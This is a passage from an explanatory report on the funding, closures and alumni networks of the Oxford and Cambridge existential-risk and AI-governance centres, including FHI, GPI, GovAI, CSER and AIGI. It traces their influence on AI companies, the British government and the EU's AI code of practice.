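Tallinn's giving at Cambridge is more surprising, because the fund's lists for 2021 to 2026 contain only $182,000 for CSER, the centre he helped to found, all of it in one round. In that round he gave $1 million to David Krueger, who was setting up an AI-safety group in a Cambridge machine-learning laboratory, outside CSER. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) shows a similar preference. This fund, part of the effective altruism movement, offered Krueger up to $200,000 and gave two people at CSER $6,917 for a research assistant. Donors who cared most about AI seem to have preferred a technical laboratory to a centre that also studied volcanoes and climate change.

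CSER found other support from the Future of Life Institute, whose $1 million helped to fund a five-year post for CSER's director. CFI has also had to look for other funders, because its ten-year Leverhulme award dates from 2016. Tallinn's $280,000 went to a CFI programme that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs, and equalled about a fifth of one year's Leverhulme funding.

GovAI has grown fastest. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending for the year at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure and roughly twice FHI's core income for its first decade. The report names Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, as funders, but does not give their shares. Tallinn's 2025 funding could have covered at most about 6% of that year's spending.

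### How close the leaders stood to effective altruism

Building a movement or working out its theory is stronger evidence of belonging to it than taking its money. By that measure, Toby Ord and William MacAskill have the strongest ties to effective altruism, because they founded it. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and promised to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. Neither man directed any of the six centres, but Ord worked at FHI and then AIGI, and MacAskill worked at GPI.

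Hilary Greaves worked on the theory of effective altruism as an academic. The Global Priorities Institute states its mission as answering questions crucial to "people seeking to do the most good", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. The first book on its list is a collection on the movement's philosophical problems that Greaves edited with Theron Pummer. Eva Vivalt, the economist who succeeded her at the institute, inherited its mission and donors.

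Nick Bostrom's relationship to effective altruism is harder to classify. *Astronomical Waste* shaped the movement's thinking and its donors funded his institute, but Bostrom had been a transhumanist since the 1990s, well before effective altruism had a name. Speaking to Ough, he talked about effective altruists much as an outsider might, blaming their culture of extreme openness for an awkward episode at FHI.

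The evidence linking Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel to effective altruism is mostly financial. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as the charity that received GovAI's money late that year. In 2023 it lists the Effective Ventures Foundation, the movement's umbrella charity. GovAI did not describe a first full year as an independent organisation until its report for 2025. Robert Trager and Michael Osborne have even weaker ties to the movement, through AIGI's grants and through Ord, who works there.

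The Cambridge leaders mostly had weaker ties to effective altruism than their Oxford counterparts. The exception is Tallinn, who gave $699,000 in 2021 to a fund that supports the movement's projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI and receives funding from Tallinn, but has criticised FHI in public. Huw Price, Martin Rees, Stephen Cave and S.M. Amadae have no comparable link in these grant records. Matthew Connelly has a very slight one, because the History Lab he leads at Columbia received $27,000 from Tallinn in 2024.

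### Trajan House and FTX

In 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House, a converted school building on the edge of central Oxford that it shared with GPI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded charities. The building's planners wanted people from different organisations to meet over lunch. Sharing a building made sense intellectually, but it also made FHI, a university institute, look like part of the effective altruism movement.

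In 2022 the movement seemed about to become much richer. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to spend heavily on longtermist causes, and MacAskill advised the exchange's charitable fund. Ough writes that half the people at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas that summer, where Bankman-Fried lived. Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. FTX collapsed that November, its customers lost access to their money, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. None of the grants in the table came from FTX, so the centres seem to have lost mainly money they had hoped to receive, along with some of their reputation.

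### Did the donors narrow the field?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had argued a year earlier, in *Democratising Risk*, that if most of a field's money comes from a few people who share one philosophy, researchers will hesitate to publish what those people might dislike. When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had feared she, Kemp and their institutions would lose funding because of it. Grantmakers replied publicly that such criticism would not count against applicants.

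That answer was probably sincere but inconclusive, because a researcher who fears losing a grant may drop an idea before any grantmaker sees it. GPI's record is better evidence. While funded largely by longtermist donors, the institute released David Thorstad's criticisms of longtermist arithmetic. Its publications list also includes his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, which criticise central arguments for fearing AI. Cremer and Kemp themselves worked at centres that took money from these donors.

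The donors' influence is easier to see in which research grew. Krueger's laboratory got $1 million while CSER got $182,000, and that difference affected what Cambridge studied without anyone needing to suppress a paper. Conventional funders had steered research too, as FHI found when it took European money to study human enhancement. But a researcher rejected by one academic funder can usually try several others with different tastes, and for many years AI safety had few other funders. Even *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI, receives money from Open Philanthropy, as the article discloses.

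Both large donors have also invested in a leading AI company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Tallinn led its first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. These investments create a conflict of interest. In 2025 GovAI advised leading AI companies on their safety policies while taking money from both men through SFF and Coefficient Giving.

Self-interest does not explain all their giving, however. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Such a halt would probably reduce the value of their Anthropic shares.

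### The freeze

FHI's success with donors put it at odds with the faculty that housed it. The institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Now that it had money with few conditions, FHI had less need to produce the kind of papers the philosophers valued.

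In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, though it later allowed a few appointments, each after negotiation. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it worldwide and had a donor willing to pay. Part of the grant would have paid for software engineers from outside the university, which made the grant so difficult for Oxford to accept that the expansion never happened. By then an FHI administrator had needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it, and staff jokingly used that number as a unit of administrative effort, the "Oxford".

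GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. It kept an office in Oxford until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in London to be nearer to officials and companies. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

FHI's attempts to escape the restrictions seem to have made things worse. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but reckoned that it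 set the institute back administratively by about a year.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote on the EA Forum that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Sandberg, who otherwise blames the faculty, concedes that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford.

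GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, worked in the same building and took money from the same donor, yet it kept recruiting after FHI no longer could. General hostility to longtermism or to effective altruists' money therefore cannot explain the freeze. GPI also wrote the kind of journal articles that philosophers reward. FHI's conduct and its unusual idea of research are the likelier causes, though the faculty has never published its reasons. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to speak to Ough.

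### The 1996 email and the end of FHI

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to a transhumanist mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of the blunt style he liked. He added a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence. In January 2023 he learned that somebody was about to publish the email, and released it himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres took this as evidence that longtermism had its roots in eugenics. Some of Bostrom's colleagues also disliked the apology.

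The university suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his staff. In August 2023, according to Ough, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By then FHI had been without its director for about seven months. Its staff could get no answers about the institute's future because the university would discuss that only with Bostrom.

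Senior researchers considered appointing a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom or moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics. They also considered leaving Oxford altogether, but many of them valued the university's name. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure from a technician asking for Hammond's computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

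FHI's former staff and the university describe its end differently. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that Bostrom complained of "pressure to conform". The university's spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that Oxford had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research, and praised FHI's contribution to a new field. According to Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, the university said privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and denied that the email had played any part.

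The dates support part of that denial. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public or FTX collapsed, so neither can have caused the original breakdown. The suspension may still have mattered, because it removed Bostrom when the institute most needed a negotiator. The official explanation, a lack of administrators, might explain why Oxford wanted to be rid of FHI, but not why the institute could not move to another department or take its grants elsewhere. FHI's staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the transfer to Physics, but have published no proof.

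After Bostrom left the university, Tallinn gave $170,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025 to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, the small organisation where Bostrom now works.

### GPI closes without giving a reason

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. The notice on its website lists its achievements but gives no reason for the closure. It had run 20 academic workshops, and young economists from its training programme had gone on to universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. GPI closed even though it followed the academic norms that FHI may have been closed for rejecting.

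Vivalt's resignation for personal reasons, which left the philosopher Adam Bales as acting director, may have contributed to GPI's closure. Funding may also have contributed, as Vivalt had said that money was harder to find than before, though she denied that GPI depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as the published grants suggested. In March 2025, four months before the closure, Open Philanthropy gave AIGI £4.25 million for technical work on governance. Donors may have been moving from philosophy towards policy as AI advanced, but one grant is not enough to show this, and neither Oxford nor GPI has said that money was the cause.

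### How the Cambridge centres lasted

Cambridge houses its two centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which was designed for them, has permanent posts and began teaching a new master's degree in 2025. Oxford's FHI had offered most of its researchers contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual people at a university that could hardly dismiss anyone. Short contracts also meant that the faculty could empty the institute by letting them expire.

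Unlike research grants, teaching brings in fees and students who expect to finish their courses, which gives a university reasons to keep a centre. It also leaves staff somewhat less free, since a lecturer with a syllabus cannot change subject as quickly as FHI's researchers did. Some jobs are still insecure under the new arrangement. CSER, for example, advertised for a director for only one year.

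AIGI, the only one of the four Oxford centres still at the university, also has a more suitable home in the Oxford Martin School, where researchers can work across faculties. However, its Open Philanthropy programme has funding for only four years, and CFI at Cambridge must now replace its founding Leverhulme grant.

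## Where leaders and alumni went in AI companies and governments, 2016–2026

By the time Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, many of its former researchers worked for AI companies or governments. Most of the evidence of influence from 2016 to 2026 consists of jobs like these, which show only that an employer wanted the person. In a few cases the company or government also adopted a text that the person had helped to write, so it probably took up some of the ideas too. Neither kind of evidence proves that the centre made a difference, because the employer might have hired someone similar and arrived at much the same policy. In almost no case can anyone say with confidence what would have happened otherwise.

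### A report from both cities

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. It had 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and CSER's Haydn Belfield contributed, as did Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

The report's main concern was that AI could reduce the work needed to carry out an attack. Fraudsters must choose between writing convincing personal emails to a few people and sending millions the same message, which will fool only a small share of them. AI that could write a personal message for every victim would remove that trade-off. The report predicted similar changes in physical attacks and political propaganda, and asked researchers to consider misuse before publishing their work.

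A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and released it in stages over nine months. Brundage had joined the company by then and helped write its account of the decision. The decision matched the report's advice, but this is weak evidence that Oxford and Cambridge changed the company's views. OpenAI staff had helped write the report, and the company had already said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to lead it to publish less.

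### From the centres to the companies

Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024, where his last role was senior adviser on AGI readiness. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

Jan Leike worked briefly at FHI before moving to DeepMind and then to OpenAI, where he became head of alignment. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. Ough credits Leike with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Every major chatbot developer came to use it. But Leike did that work with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI after leaving FHI, so FHI deserves little credit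 for it beyond having employed him early.

FHI has a better claim to credit for TruthfulQA, a test that its researcher Owain Evans built with colleagues in 2021. It has 817 questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, such as a superstition or a conspiracy theory. The best model at the time answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for people. OpenAI and Meta later reported their own models' scores on it, though they had plenty of other tests to choose from.

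Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind in 2021. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, and three more of the centre's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows worked there. He was one of three people who signed the 2024 announcement of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar policies, so Google DeepMind would probably have adopted one without Dafoe.

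The foundation that grew out of Dafoe's research on "cooperative AI" is stronger evidence that a centre mattered. The field studies how AI systems can work together and with people. GovAI credits Dafoe's research with the creation of the $15 million philanthropic foundation, and CSER's *Allan Dafoe* lists him as a co-founder. Because the same people proposed the field and set up the foundation to fund it, the foundation probably would not exist in the same form without them. Its research director, Lewis Hammond, is another former FHI researcher.

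Cambridge's best-known links with AI companies came through senior scientists. Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's first deputy director, became chief scientist at Uber and later a vice-president of research at Google. Murray Shanahan, who led CFI's branch at Imperial College London, joined DeepMind in 2017. Both were established AI researchers whom these companies would have wanted even if CFI had never existed.

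The Global Priorities Institute had a looser connection with OpenAI. It published a paper on economic growth and existential risk by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who according to Sandberg was an intern at FHI when he worked on the subject. Aschenbrenner later joined the OpenAI team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, and the company dismissed him in 2024. His long essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June, urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares some of this background, has spent years warning against such calls.

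### The OpenAI board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also sat on GovAI's advisory board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board and are now on GovAI's board of directors.

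The episode shows that OpenAI and GovAI drew directors from the same small circle, but not that GovAI directed anything. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, to outvote the rest of the board. Toner's later public complaints were about what Altman had told the board or kept from it. The decision did not last because the employees and investors had more power than the directors.

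### The British government

No alumna of the six centres has risen higher in government than Jade Leung. She helped to found GovAI at FHI and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She then led governance work at OpenAI, where she worked from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). After that she became chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

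That job covered growth as well as danger. In *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), the government asked her to help Britain "unlock the benefits" of the technology and prepare for its effects. When she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, ministers thanked her for building up AISI, for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on part-time as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

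Farewell tributes are usually generous, but this one at least names things she worked on. If it is accurate, Leung made a difference. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to GovAI, because by 2025 she had also worked at OpenAI and spent about two years in government.

People also moved from government to Oxford. Henry de Zoete was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), in *Henry de Zoete*, credits him with leading the British side of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the first large meeting of governments on AI safety, and with setting up AISI. He joined AIGI only afterwards, so Oxford cannot take credit for either. By November 2026 he was back in government as one of AISI's two directors, and in that role he co-wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

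Some of the centres' texts also reached ministers. *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, had authors from Oxford, including Toby Ord, Leung and Markus Anderljung, and from Cambridge, including Belfield and Jess Whittlestone. Sandberg records that the Paymaster General, a government minister, spoke favourably of it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published the report, later employed Whittlestone to lead its AI policy work, and she is now a senior adviser there.

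Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations, but his influence is easiest to trace in speeches. In a 2021 address to the UN General Assembly, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, borrowed Ord's image of humanity as a teenager just old enough to get into serious trouble. Johnson was arguing for action on climate change ahead of that year's Glasgow conference, though, and would have held that position without Ord.

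*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) is more likely to have had real influence. Anderljung wrote it with more than 20 others, including Leung, Whittlestone, Avin, Brundage and Robert Trager. They called for safety standards for the most capable models, a duty on developers to report to governments, and enforcement powers. That September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The paper may have helped spread the word "frontier", though four AI companies had founded a Frontier Model Forum in July. British ministers adopted this vocabulary much faster than they took up the proposals for binding law.

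Avin reached officials and company staff through *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run governments and AI companies and see how their rivalry develops. He led its design, and his team developed it at FHI in 2019. The game may well have changed how some players think, but it didn't produce a text that governments could adopt.

### The European code

Anderljung had been seconded to the British Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. His work for the European Union had a clearer effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy regulators in some other way.

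The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code. Anderljung was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which covered "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). This concerns how a company organises itself to manage risks, rather than the technical safeguards it builds into a model. Marta Ziosi of AIGI was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, which covered identifying and assessing risks.

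Nobody outside the process can tell exactly what Anderljung wrote. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups describe leading the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter together. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list nine people on the title page without dividing the text among them. The commitments closest to his group's subject require companies to:

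- decide who inside the company is responsible for managing each kind of risk;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- keep records and publish summaries where these are needed to reduce risk.

The European Commission approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. Those companies make the models that the Oxford and Cambridge researchers worried about most.

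This is the strongest case of an adopted text in the centres' history. But the AI Act had already laid down the basic duties, which any vice-chair would have had to cover, and about a thousand interested parties took part in the consultation. Anderljung's influence was probably on how precise or strict particular requirements are, which matters to the companies but is nearly impossible for an outsider to measure.

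There is less evidence about the part the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) played in the international summits. According to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*, AIGI held a closed meeting in New Delhi before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and India's technology ministry recognised the meeting as an official preparatory event. Trager and de Zoete both took part. Such events give researchers a chance to be heard, but they do not show what officials did with the advice.

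### GovAI's fellows

GovAI also trains people for such jobs. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. Its annual report lists 81 seasonal fellows, who spend three months on a supervised project, although Garfinkel's introduction to the report gives 74. The higher figure is 125% more than in 2024, which implies 36 fellows that year. If nearly all the applications were for these fellowships, GovAI accepted about one in 220.

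GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This figure must describe earlier groups, since most of the 2025 fellows had finished less than a year before the report appeared. It doesn't measure how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and because GovAI picks one applicant in 220, it will mostly pick people who already have good prospects.

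A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show the fellowship's effect. If, for illustration, 45% of them found similar jobs, the fellowship would account for 15 percentage points of the 60%, or about 12 people in a group of 81. If these applicants did as well as the fellows, it would account for none. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, which would be far more informative if it included these applicants.

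The same percentage from Cambridge would mean something different, because several of the students on CFI's part-time master's course in AI ethics already have careers when they arrive. A count of those working on AI a year later would include many who were already doing so before the course. A fair comparison would have to record what people did both before and after it.

### Overlapping posts in 2026

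The centres share staff and board members as well as alumni. Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), is also GovAI's international governance lead. Garfinkel was on AIGI's staff list in 2026. Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, was on GovAI's board at the start of the year but had left by late November. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge, is still on the board.

| Person | Link with GovAI | Link with AIGI | Other post |
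|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Trager | International governance lead | Co-director | – |
| Ben Garfinkel | Executive director | Postdoctoral researcher | – |
| Toby Ord | Board member in early 2026 | Senior researcher | – |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Board member | – | Programme director at CFI, Cambridge |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and affiliate | Visiting fellow | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder and affiliate | – | Vice-chair of AISI |
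| Henry de Zoete | – | Senior adviser and visiting fellow | Director at AISI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | – | Visiting fellow | Anthropic, by November 2025 |

Rajkumar was another vice-chair of the European code. Four months after the code was published, he spoke at a GovAI event as a member of Anthropic's international policy staff. Younger researchers make similar moves. MATS describes Benjamin Bucknall as a doctoral student affiliated with AIGI who had recently been a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at AISI.

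Some overlap is natural in a new field with few specialists, and someone who has worked in both a laboratory and a ministry may give better advice to each. The link with donors is more awkward, since Michael Aird, a GovAI affiliate, runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI.

### Does the network have too much influence?

In 2023, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people linked to effective altruism had helped to turn the British government's attention towards extreme risks from AI. Brendan Bordelon, also in Politico that year, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had written about structural risks with Dafoe. Critics told Bordelon that such advisers drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as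 discrimination, and towards rules that might favour the largest companies.

Horizon defends itself by saying that it takes no position on legislation and that offices choose their own fellows. Garfinkel similarly defends GovAI's training by arguing that governments are short of people who understand AI and that somebody has to supply them. Both arguments are reasonable up to a point, but an office can choose only among the candidates it sees, and donors help decide who those are.

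In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found a close community that recruited through fellowships, online forums and prizes, and got much of its money from the same few donors. Newcomers learned which problems counted as important as they learned how to work on them. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher argument that year in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of beliefs that includes transhumanism and longtermism, and to the wealthy people who hold them.

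Gebru and Torres are right that some of the people who warned about superintelligence also helped to build AI companies. But their account fits Bostrom better than it fits GovAI or the Cambridge centres, where much of the work concerns ordinary problems of regulation. The alumni also disagree with each other, as Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh do about China. And AI companies have far more money for lobbying than any of these centres, so a smaller network might leave officials more dependent on the companies' own experts.

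That last argument would be stronger if the network were more separate from the companies. AISI tests Google DeepMind's models, and AISI's vice-chair helped to found GovAI with Dafoe, who is now a senior director at Google DeepMind. GovAI advises both governments and AI companies. There is no evidence that anyone has been lenient as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check because much of the testing and advice is confidential.
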